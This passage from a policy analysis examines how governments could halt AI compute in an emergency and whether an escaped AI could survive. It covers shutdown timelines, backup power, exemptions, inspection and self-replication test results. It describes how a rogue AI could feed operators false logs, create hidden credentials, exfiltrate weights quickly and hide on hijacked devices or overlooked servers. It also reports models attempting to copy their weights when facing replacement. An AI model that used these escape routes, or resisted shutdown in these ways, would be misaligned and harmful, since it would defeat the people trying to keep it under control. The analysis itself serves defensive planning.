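The exchanges had few operators, regular practice and authority settled in advance, and they stopped within seconds. The order against Anthropic also involved few operators, but nobody had practised it and officials had to improvise the legal basis. About five sixths of the time between Amazon's warning and the loss of access passed before the order arrived. For a cooperative company, preparing the order in advance would therefore save more time than a quicker off switch. In the air traffic shutdown, by contrast, Sliney decided within minutes of the news from the Pentagon, and landing the aircraft took most of the time.

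Having few operators matters most when the cut must be very deep. Suppose *n* operators each control an equal share of the world's AI compute, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping within five hours. The chance that all of them stop in time is 0.95ⁿ. A 90 per cent cut is still possible if one in ten operators fails to stop in time, but a 99 per cent cut allows only one failure in a hundred.

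| Equal-sized operators | Chance of a 90 per cent cut within five hours | Chance of a 99 per cent cut within five hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 4 | 81 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 20 | 92 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 100 | 99 per cent | 4 per cent |

If each of a hundred equally sized operators had an independent 95 per cent chance of shutting down on time, they would almost certainly achieve a 90 per cent cut in compute by the deadline, but almost certainly not a 99 per cent cut. The 95 per cent is a guess, real operators differ greatly in size, and they might fail together, for instance if a court blocked the order for all of them. Still, a government that wants a 99 per cent cut has to worry about its slowest operators, while one that wants 90 per cent can concentrate on the largest.

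No AI tried to resist any of the real shutdowns, so the times below are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

| Case | Warning to order | Order to effect | Few operators? | Practised? | Authority settled beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND exercise | No halt ordered, and a week of game time before players knew the cause | Not tested | No | No plan existed | Not tested |
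| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About a day | Under 5 hours | Yes | No | No |
| US airspace, order to land | 39 minutes from the second crash | 2.6 to 4.4 hours | Yes, one agency directed all traffic | Partly, through routine work and earlier exercises | Partly, since the manager acted without waiting for headquarters |
| US stock exchanges | None, because the halt is automatic | Seconds | Yes | Yes, four times a year | Yes, since 1988 |
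| Iran's internet | Unknown | 2.25 hours from the start of the main cut | Yes | Yes, in earlier shutdowns | Probably |

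## Carrying out the order at data centres

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it knew where the copies were and the companies running them cooperated. An order is much harder to carry out if the AI is on machines whose owner refuses to act or doesn't know it is there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps the United States could take, from closer monitoring to cutting off electricity. Its central finding is that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut the power to an escaped AI both quickly and lawfully.

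### Six steps

The actors and the reasons for failure in this table come from Colgan and colleagues. The times are rough estimates, based where possible on recent incidents and shutdowns.

| Step | Who acts | How long it might take | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor the AI | Developer, or the firm using the model | Half an hour with good monitoring, months without it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
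| Revoke its credentials and disconnect it voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | Minutes for known accounts, days to find the rest | The AI has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Under five hours, as with Fable 5 | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | Hours if the operator is willing, days or weeks if a court has to compel it | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
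| Cut the network by order | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | Hours for the main links, longer for the last few | One missed route is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Under a second to open the switch, days or more to get the authority | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

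Colgan and colleagues illustrate the steps with an AI agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Revoking the agent's credentials fails because it has created others through the firm's verified account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the agent down because it only licensed out the underlying model and doesn't control the adapted agent or its hardware. The only party left to shut it down is the data centre's operator, which may never have heard of the agent.

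Cutting power becomes relevant only if the earlier steps have failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might have turned the company's own monitoring and credentials against it, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. These failures are more likely to happen together than they would be by chance because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a capable AI would try to cause them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

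The steps are listed from most precise to bluntest, which may not be the best order in an emergency. The weights of a trillion-parameter model could be copied out over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. If staff spent a day looking for stolen passwords before disconnecting the network, the AI would have time to copy itself many times. It would be safer to unplug the network first, since this damages nothing and staff can reverse it in minutes.

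Automation could help with the early steps. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. These might stop a model before anyone has reached a manager, but only on machines that OpenAI's software controls.

### A fast switch and slow law

A utility can cut off a building almost instantly. When a power line failed in Virginia in July 2026, automatic equipment isolated the fault within a twentieth of a second. The delay in cutting off an AI would come from the law. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer that threatens people thousands of miles away.

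The federal government has emergency powers over electricity under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Energy Department has mostly used them to let power plants run at full output during heat waves and cold snaps, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In May 2026, it used them to let PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., direct data centres to start their backup generators when blackouts threaten, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). Switching to generators takes the data centres off the grid but keeps their computers running, whereas a halt would require the computers to stop.

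Local governments' powers would have a similar gap. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities keep the right to cut a data centre's electricity temporarily in an emergency, but the recommendation is meant for shortages of power for homes. A clause written for such shortages might not cover an AI attacking hospitals in another state.

Colgan and colleagues therefore think the courts are the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day in an urgent case, without first hearing the other side. Government lawyers would still need to identify a law that entitled them to the order, and Heatmap News notes that the process could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

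A search warrant might be quicker for a single site. FBI agents seize servers as evidence of crimes, and a judge can approve a warrant the same day they request it. In June 2011, agents looking for one customer's machines raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, and took three racks of equipment from the hosting company DigitalOne. The seizure knocked unrelated websites offline. A warrant would work only if investigators knew where the AI was, and they couldn't raid a thousand sites on the same afternoon.

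The finding by Colgan and colleagues covers only American authority over facilities that run American frontier models, and it assumes the AI can't quickly move elsewhere. They say shutting down the facilities is unlikely to work if the AI can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They also have in mind a moderately dangerous system. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, but the engineer at the switch would still have to decide whether to obey.

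### Backup power

Even a lawful and immediate power cut might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia alone has had three such events since 2024.

| Date | Load that left the grid | Data centres involved | When the load returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts | 60 to 70 | Hours later |
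| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 megawatts | About 40 | Not reported |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts | Not reported | Within 30 minutes |

The load figures come from PJM. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) gives the count for 2025 and reports that those sites had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. Data Center Dynamics reports the slow return in 2024, and *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports the quick one in 2026.

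The American Public Power Association explains that in 2024, a line fault caused six brief voltage dips, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and the data centres' own equipment then disconnected them from the grid. According to NS Energy, a controller usually counts voltage disturbances and, after three in a minute, switches the site to its backup supply until someone manually switches it back. Batteries carry the load while the generators start.

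If a utility cut the power to stop an AI, the same batteries would take over before the chips lost power, and the same generators would follow. The Virginia events lasted from half an hour to several hours, so they don't show how long the generators could have kept running. Many operators store enough diesel for a day or more, and could keep running as long as fuel deliveries continued. An order to cut power would therefore have to cover the generators, the batteries and the fuel deliveries, and someone would have to enter the data centre to enforce it.

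Some data centres won't need the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data centre in West Texas with no grid connection, and that Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts nearby with the oil company Chevron. SpaceX's AI division is already using dozens of temporary gas turbines to help expand its Colossus site, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. To cut the power to such a site, officials would have to close a gas pipeline or stop the turbines.

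Some AI sites may be easier to stop than an ordinary data centre because they lack backup generators. Microsoft said in 2025 that its new site in Atlanta had no backup generators for its AI chips, because the local grid was reliable enough. A training run can resume from its last saved version after an outage, so some developers may decide that generators aren't worth the money. A register of data centres should therefore record what backup power each one has and how long it would last.

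### Choosing the narrowest step that works

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by level as a way to avoid cutting off more than necessary. The levels run from the chips and buildings up to the software and networks through which an AI acts. Each has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to stop something at that level, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

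Every level also has narrow and broad options. On the network, a carrier could block one address or cut the connections between many addresses. Inside a data centre, the operator could disconnect one chip or everything. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which would take more coordination and do more damage to bystanders.

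For the agent in the colocation centre, this approach gives a more practical answer than cutting grid power. The incident comes from one firm's rented racks. The intervention owner is the building's operator, whose technicians could unplug those racks from the network and the power supply while the other tenants carried on. The backup generators would not keep the machines running, because the technicians would disconnect them after the point where backup power comes in. Investigators could then check whether the attacks on the hospitals and utilities had stopped.

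To shut down only the data centre running the AI, officials would need to know which one it was, and they may not. If they knew only the city, they would have to choose between many buildings. If they knew only that the AI existed, they would have to either wait or order a compute pause.

### From one building to the whole world

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that RAND scientist Michael Vermeer calls a local cutoff technically trivial and a global one almost impossible. The difficulty of a global halt depends mostly on how many sites and companies would have to act.

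The 60 or so largest sites hold about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so closing them would still leave about 29 million of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents running. The next table shows how many smaller sites would also have to close, based on different guesses at their average size.

| Average size of the smaller sites | More sites to close for a 90 per cent cut | More sites to close for a 99 per cent cut |
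| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 H100-equivalents | About 500 | About 580 |
| 20,000 H100-equivalents | About 1,260 | About 1,440 |
| 5,000 H100-equivalents | About 5,000 | About 5,800 |

There are far fewer companies than data centres, because one company may own dozens of sites. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle own a large share of the world's AI chips, and they can stop work at many sites from central control systems. A government with emergency contacts at a few dozen companies could probably reach most of the compute within an hour. But the central systems are an obvious target for a misaligned AI, so each site would need someone who could shut it down by hand without waiting for on-screen instructions.

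Compute is concentrated in a few countries too. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different. If the survey's figures are roughly right, an American order would fall short of a 90 per cent cut even if every US site obeyed it.

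Officials would also need a list of sites, and electricity regulators may soon produce part of one. After the Virginia events, NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, drafted rules to register the owners and operators of large computing sites. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November. The draft that Wharton described in August would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines.

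At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, a 50-megawatt site could hold about 34,000 H100s, more than enough to run thousands of copies of a large model. Many smaller sites would be missing from the register. A Harvard study covered in PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026) found that the 400 largest American data centres used nearly 2 per cent of the country's electricity, which works out at an average of about 23 megawatts each. The study isn't limited to AI sites, and sites have grown since it ended in April 2025. Sites like Amazon's in West Texas would also be missing, because they have no grid connection to register.

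### Shutting down in order

Stopping every chip at once could damage the grid. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid run by the US operator PJM. PJM explains that the sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Power plants then had to reduce their output quickly, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. The event had no serious effect on reliability, but it involved less than 4 per cent of PJM's load.

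A pause could also damage equipment at the data centres. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in power demand are already causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out. Owners would be more willing to obey or rehearse an order if it didn't damage their equipment.

An orderly shutdown need not take long. Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of AI computing and its grid operator can absorb the loss of one gigawatt every ten minutes. The last gigawatt would go off an hour and a half after the first. Officials could start with the sites most likely to hold the misaligned AI, and cut every site's outside network connections at the outset so that an AI at a later site couldn't use the wait to escape. Grid operators would need to prepare the schedule beforehand to know which power plants to turn down.

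At each site, staff would first isolate the network, then stop the jobs and switch off the racks. Before cutting the power, they should save the suspected model's weights and logs to storage with no network connection. Switching off erases whatever the chips hold in working memory, including the AI's current plans. Investigators would want that data, but staff shouldn't keep the machines on to retrieve it if the AI were still doing harm.

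### Exemptions

Hospitals could mostly keep working through a halt that applied only to AI chips, because their patient records, laboratory systems and telephones generally run on ordinary processors. A power cut would stop everything in a building. In the slides that accompany Wharton's presentation, Dominion, Virginia's main utility, repeats the claim that northern Virginia's two data centre clusters handle 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify and may be far too high, but even if the true share were a tenth of that, cutting power there would be a disaster for people who never use AI. For this reason alone, a compute pause should stop the AI chips and leave the electricity on.

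Some essential services will depend on AI. A hospital may use a model to read scans, and a bank may use one to detect fraud. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need plans for one. If essential services have no fallback, officials will want to exempt them, and the exemptions could use up all the compute still allowed to run. A 99 per cent cut leaves about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so if each kept 66 H100-equivalents, there would be almost nothing left for anyone else.

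Few hospitals own such chips, though. They send requests to a cloud company, whose machines also serve advertisers, students and software firms, so exempting a hospital requires keeping part of the cloud running. The company has to separate the hospital's requests from everyone else's. It also has a financial reason to define medical use broadly, since only exempt chips earn money during the pause. A developer could offer a free health service and keep a cluster running to support it.

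An AI could exploit an exemption. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' example had already entered hospital systems, so exempting hospitals would leave some of its access in place. A misaligned AI that knew the rules would try to reach an exempt site before the order came.

Governments could close most of these gaps by exempting particular tasks rather than customers. For example, a hospital could keep an approved version of a scan-reading model on machines that ran nothing else and connected only to the hospital. The operator would not be allowed to train or replace the model during the halt. Each exemption would expire after a week or so unless the hospital showed that it still had no other way to do the work. Officials could also limit the total number of exemptions in advance, so that once the limit was reached, anyone who wanted another would have to say whose should be removed.

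This would take a lot of preparation. Cloud companies normally spread customers across shared machines because that is cheaper, and moving a service to separate machines might take weeks. Hospitals would also have to find out which of their suppliers use AI, which many probably don't know.

### Checking that the machines are off

Grid meters alone can't reliably show whether a data centre has shut down. In Virginia on 22 July, the grid operator saw 3,800 megawatts of demand disappear while the computers went on working. An official who checked only the grid meters that morning would have concluded that many data centres had shut down. Meters would have to measure the power going into the racks, whatever its source.

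Even a good power meter is better for checking a small cut in computing than a large one. If the owner of a 145-megawatt cluster secretly kept one chip in a hundred running, those chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which could easily pass for the power used by lighting, pumps and ordinary servers. Chips that are switched on but idle also use perhaps a tenth of their full power, so an idle cluster can draw about as much as one with a tenth of its chips running at full power and the rest off. To avoid this confusion, the order should require operators to disconnect the racks, not just stop the jobs.

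The operator's records are the weakest evidence that the chips are off, since the AI may have falsified them. A person can check more directly by opening the switches that feed the racks, locking them and fixing a numbered seal to each lock. Anyone restarting the chips would then have to break a seal. Between visits, officials could look for signs of activity, such as heat from the cooling equipment, traffic on the fibre lines or deliveries of diesel.

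Keeping two inspectors at each of 1,300 sites around the clock, in three shifts, would take about 7,800 people, and few people now have the training. In the first days, officials would have to keep permanent teams for the largest sites and rely on seals and surprise visits at most sites. Chip licences would ease the shortage if manufacturers had built them in, because a chip would stop when its licence lapsed, even with no inspector present.

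## Whether an escaped AI could survive the halt

Inspectors can seal only the machines they know about, and an AI that escaped before the order may be running on others. It might have one copy in a known data centre, or copies spread across several cloud companies or thousands of small machines in homes and offices.

| Where the copies are | What a compute pause does | What could survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
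| One known data centre | Stops the AI, though unplugging its racks would do the same | The saved weights, and any copy nobody has found |
| Several clouds | Stops most copies without anyone having to find them | Copies on exempt or overlooked machines |
| Scattered small machines | Stops none of them, but keeps the AI from moving to better hardware | Nearly everything |

If the only copy of the AI is in a known building, a worldwide pause is unnecessary. Officials might still order a pause if they doubted that it was the only copy.

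An AI's weights stay on the drives after it is switched off, so whoever turns the machines back on could restart it without knowing. Before then, someone would have to search the storage at every site the AI might have reached, which is a much bigger job than cutting the power.

A pause is most useful against copies spread across several clouds. But a cut that leaves some chips running may leave some copies running too. If there are *k* copies, and each has an independent chance *r* of being on hardware that stays on, the chance that at least one survives is

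1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

| Copies when the pause begins | 10 per cent of hardware stays on | 1 per cent stays on | 0.1 per cent stays on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 | Over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent |

Even a 99 per cent cut in running hardware would probably miss at least one of a hundred copies. Inspecting the machines that stay on would help as much as a deeper cut. If 1 per cent of the hardware stays on and inspectors catch nine in ten of the copies there, the AI's chances of survival are those in the last column. A single surviving copy would be far weaker than a hundred, so the pause would still have achieved a good deal.

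### How much hardware a copy needs

Compressing each parameter from one byte to half a byte (4 bits) usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, and it shrinks a trillion-parameter model to 500 gigabytes. The table shows how many chips it takes just to hold the weights.

| Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes | Consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
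| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 7 | 21 |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 1 | 3 |
| 27 billion | 13.5 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |

A running model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. If that adds a quarter, the trillion-parameter model needs 625 gigabytes, which fits on eight data-centre chips. Manufacturers commonly sell these chips eight to a server, so one machine the size of a large suitcase could run a full copy. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, it would draw about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home car charger and too little to make an electricity company suspicious. Colgan and colleagues note more generally that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

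Running the same model on 21 home computers is much harder because they have to communicate over the internet. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all the model's layers in order. If each computer holds a slice of the layers, every token crosses the internet 21 times. At 50 milliseconds a crossing, the transfers alone take about one second per token. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly three hours, compared with just over three minutes on a server that produces 50 tokens a second.

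The computers could work on other tasks while they waited, so slow links reduce the speed of each task more than they reduce the total work done. Home computers are also unreliable. If each of the 21 is on 95 per cent of the time, all 21 are on together only 34 per cent of the time, so the AI would need spares.

Using scattered machines slows training more than inference, because training requires the machines to repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. Sending 500 gigabytes over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes more than two days. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often, but an AI confined to scattered machines would still struggle to train a stronger successor.

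Smaller models avoid most of these problems because they fit on one card. The best of them trail the frontier by only about a year, so a limit based on today's largest models may not hold for long. An escaped AI might use small models as helpers, but it would then have to ensure they shared its aims, a problem its own developers failed to solve.

### Hardware outside the data centres

Nobody counts the privately owned hardware that can run a capable model, so the figures below are guesses. Each could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

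| Hardware | Number in use | Speed of each compared with an H100 | Total in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes | 4.5 million | A third | 1.5 million |
| Graphics cards with 8 to 16 gigabytes | 100 million | A twentieth | 5 million |
| Macs and similar computers with at least 32 gigabytes | 15 million | A sixtieth | 250,000 |

The total is close to 7 million H100-equivalents. That is equal to about a sixth of the compute in the world's data centres, and well over ten times what would still be running after a 99 per cent cut. Buterin's pause would deliberately exempt all of it.

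An AI could take over only a fraction of these machines. If it got 1 per cent of them, it would have 1.2 million computers with the combined computing power of about 67,500 H100s. The 45,000 largest cards could hold about 2,100 copies of a trillion-parameter model, all running slowly. Taking over that many machines would be a huge criminal operation, but a network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf had more than 2 million at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers.

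Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, think small models may be only months away from being able to spread across devices like those (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the details. The researchers bought 15 TV boxes for $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or 10,000 tokens in about seven hours. They calculated that 2 million hijacked devices could run 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to about 40 H100s.

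Forty H100s is one ten-thousandth of the computing power that would remain after a 99 per cent cut. Even forty may be too high an estimate, because the 15 boxes shared a local network and few homes have 15 of them. An AI running only on such devices would be very hard to remove, but it would run slowly and have little computing power to use in a conflict.

Overlooked servers would be a much better refuge for an escaped AI than TV boxes. If the pause missed one data-centre chip in a thousand, 40,000 H100-equivalents would keep running, enough for 5,000 servers that could each run a full copy of a trillion-parameter model at normal speed. Finding small clusters in office basements and university departments would therefore weaken an escaped AI more than cleaning up TV boxes would.

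### What replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can copy themselves to new machines. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rate on these self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, and it cautions that the relevant abilities are improving only in its controlled, simplified environments.

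The institute's benchmark, RepliBench, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying there. In early results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. According to AISI, models could set up copies on cloud servers but had trouble passing identity checks and building copies that would last.

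*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps together. The researchers, from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, asked models to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and leave a working AI there. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs.

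| Model | Released | Attempts that left a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33 per cent |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights. This showed that they could install a copy of a model, but to escape themselves, they would also have to steal well-guarded weights from their developers. Qwen models could copy themselves without stealing weights. One with 27 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. In a separate trial, it spread through three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours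 and 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction.

Other groups have had similar results. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a university prototype that runs on the machines it takes over. It found weaknesses about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them in 53 per cent of those cases and copied itself after 88 per cent of successful exploits, for an overall success rate of about 37 per cent. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2, another model with public weights, spread a small model to all eight machines on an isolated network in four runs out of five, and to seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected models of that size to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they improved at the usual rate.

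All of these environments were easier targets than a well-defended company. The machines in Palisade's main tests each had one simple flaw and no other defences. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's tests left out some security steps. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not yet replicate itself, because it needs so much hardware.

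That objection is good for the largest models but weak for small ones. A 13.5-gigabyte file is smaller than many video games, and many networks have nobody monitoring their traffic. The models in the table also now have stronger successors.

A model that can replicate won't necessarily try, but Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more than half of the models tested attempted it under pressure, and others in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they were about to be replaced. They also report that Anthropic has removed replication from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer holds up releases because of it. A developer could therefore find that its new model replicates reliably and still release it without violating its own policy.

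### Surviving without help

An AI that has copied itself still has to keep the copies running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an AI system as self-sovereign if it can sustain itself by acquiring and spending resources without ongoing human involvement. One test is whether its income covers what it spends on inference, storage and other services.

Running a single copy of the AI on eight data-centre chips would cost about $175,000 a year, at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per chip. METR (2024) estimated that AI agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of one type of email fraud, and found no decisive barrier to stop them multiplying into the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. At that rent, $200 million a year would pay for more than 1,100 eight-chip servers.

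During a compute pause, the AI could no longer rent more hardware on the open market, because cloud companies would have almost none to offer. It would have to steal computing power, buy servers privately or pay someone to break the rules. Hijacked home computers would cost it nothing, since their owners pay for the electricity.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss of control would probably require. They failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. The report also said that the length of task agents could manage had been doubling every seven months, a rate that would make it about 2.7 times as long by December. Some of the agents in the summer's break-ins worked for more than a day, so the report's judgement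 of how long agents can keep going already looks dated.

An AI can keep running more easily when nobody is trying to stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded, as quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, that the agents of that period could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR warned that the risk could rise quickly.

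As of December 2026, leading models could probably spread through badly defended networks and last for days, but nobody appears to have shown one surviving for months while skilled people hunted it. AI companies' unreleased models may be better at spreading and surviving. Every current AI also depends on people to run power stations and make replacement chips. Most chips last more than a year, so this dependence wouldn't end a one-year escape, but an AI would need human help or capable robots to survive for decades.

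### When an AI becomes uncontainable

An AI becomes uncontainable when it has enough copies beyond the reach of every remaining shutdown measure to keep acting, and can replace copies at least as fast as people remove them. An AI could survive the halt without meeting these conditions. A copy on a drive in a drawer isn't doing anything, and a copy on one TV box can do very little.

The second condition is simple to express. If the number of copies doubles every *T* days when nobody interferes, people have to remove at least

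1 − 2^(−1/*T*)

of them each day to stop the growth. That is 50 per cent a day if the AI doubles daily, 21 per cent if it takes three days, 9 per cent if it takes a week and 5 per cent if it takes two weeks. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI spreading through household devices to double in a matter of days. Many of those devices never receive security updates, so removing even 9 per cent a day would be a great achievement.

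Slow spread gives people time. Going from one device to 2 million takes about 21 doublings, or 15 weeks at five days each. An AI could spread through servers far faster. The Qwen model in Palisade's trial needed about 54 minutes for each new machine. If every copy always succeeded at that pace, there would be a thousand copies after nine hours, which is less than half the time that a well-rehearsed government might need to issue an order against one company. Actual spread would be slower, because most attempts in the tests failed and the AI would soon run out of poorly defended machines with a suitable chip.

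A large model's file is so big that it would take days to pass from one home computer to the next, but it can leave a data centre in minutes. The most dangerous period is therefore while the AI still has access to data-centre connections.

A broader pause or better tools for cleaning hijacked devices would delay the point of no return, and smaller models with the same abilities would make it come sooner.

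An uncontainable AI might still fail to do anything catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the spread of harm, the failure of human intervention and the failure of recovery as three successive stages, and argues that evidence for one is not evidence for the others. People live with computer worms they have never managed to eradicate, for example. But an AI could change its methods, and might get access to much better hardware when the pause ends.

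### Last resorts

If an AI were loose around the world and about to cause a catastrophe, governments might consider measures far more destructive than a compute pause. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

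One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear weapons exploded in space send out bursts of energy that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering just a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, with gaps of unknown length between them. Without trying it, nobody can tell how much equipment would fail. A metal-sided building with no windows cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The attack could ruin the power grids that people need while an AI restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

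Another option is to shut down the global internet, which Vermeer divides into three approaches.

| Approach | What it would take | Why an AI might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the main networks from directing traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | It could set up routes through smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them American | It could use the numerical addresses directly, and stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day |
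| Disconnect exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private cables and satellites would remain |

Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for distant copies to work together. But it would not remove any copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. They would also lose the usual means of sending and checking orders for a compute pause, along with much of what keeps banks, hospitals and power companies working.

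Vermeer's remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find copies of it and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to beat an unrestrained AI that people could lose control of it as well. Restrictions strong enough to prevent that might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

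The main advantage of an AI sent to hunt down a rogue AI would be hardware. The rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines while defenders tried to stop it, whereas the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. A compute pause would remove that advantage unless governments reserved chips for the hunter.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine these measures, starting with specialised AI, cutting internet connections to slow the rogue AI's spread, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse for an extreme emergency. Even the combination might fail, so Vermeer mainly emphasises preventing such an emergency, and adds that countries could have more options if they planned together beforehand. A standby compute pause is one example of such planning, though the study doesn't assess it.

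### Whether a pause would help the defenders

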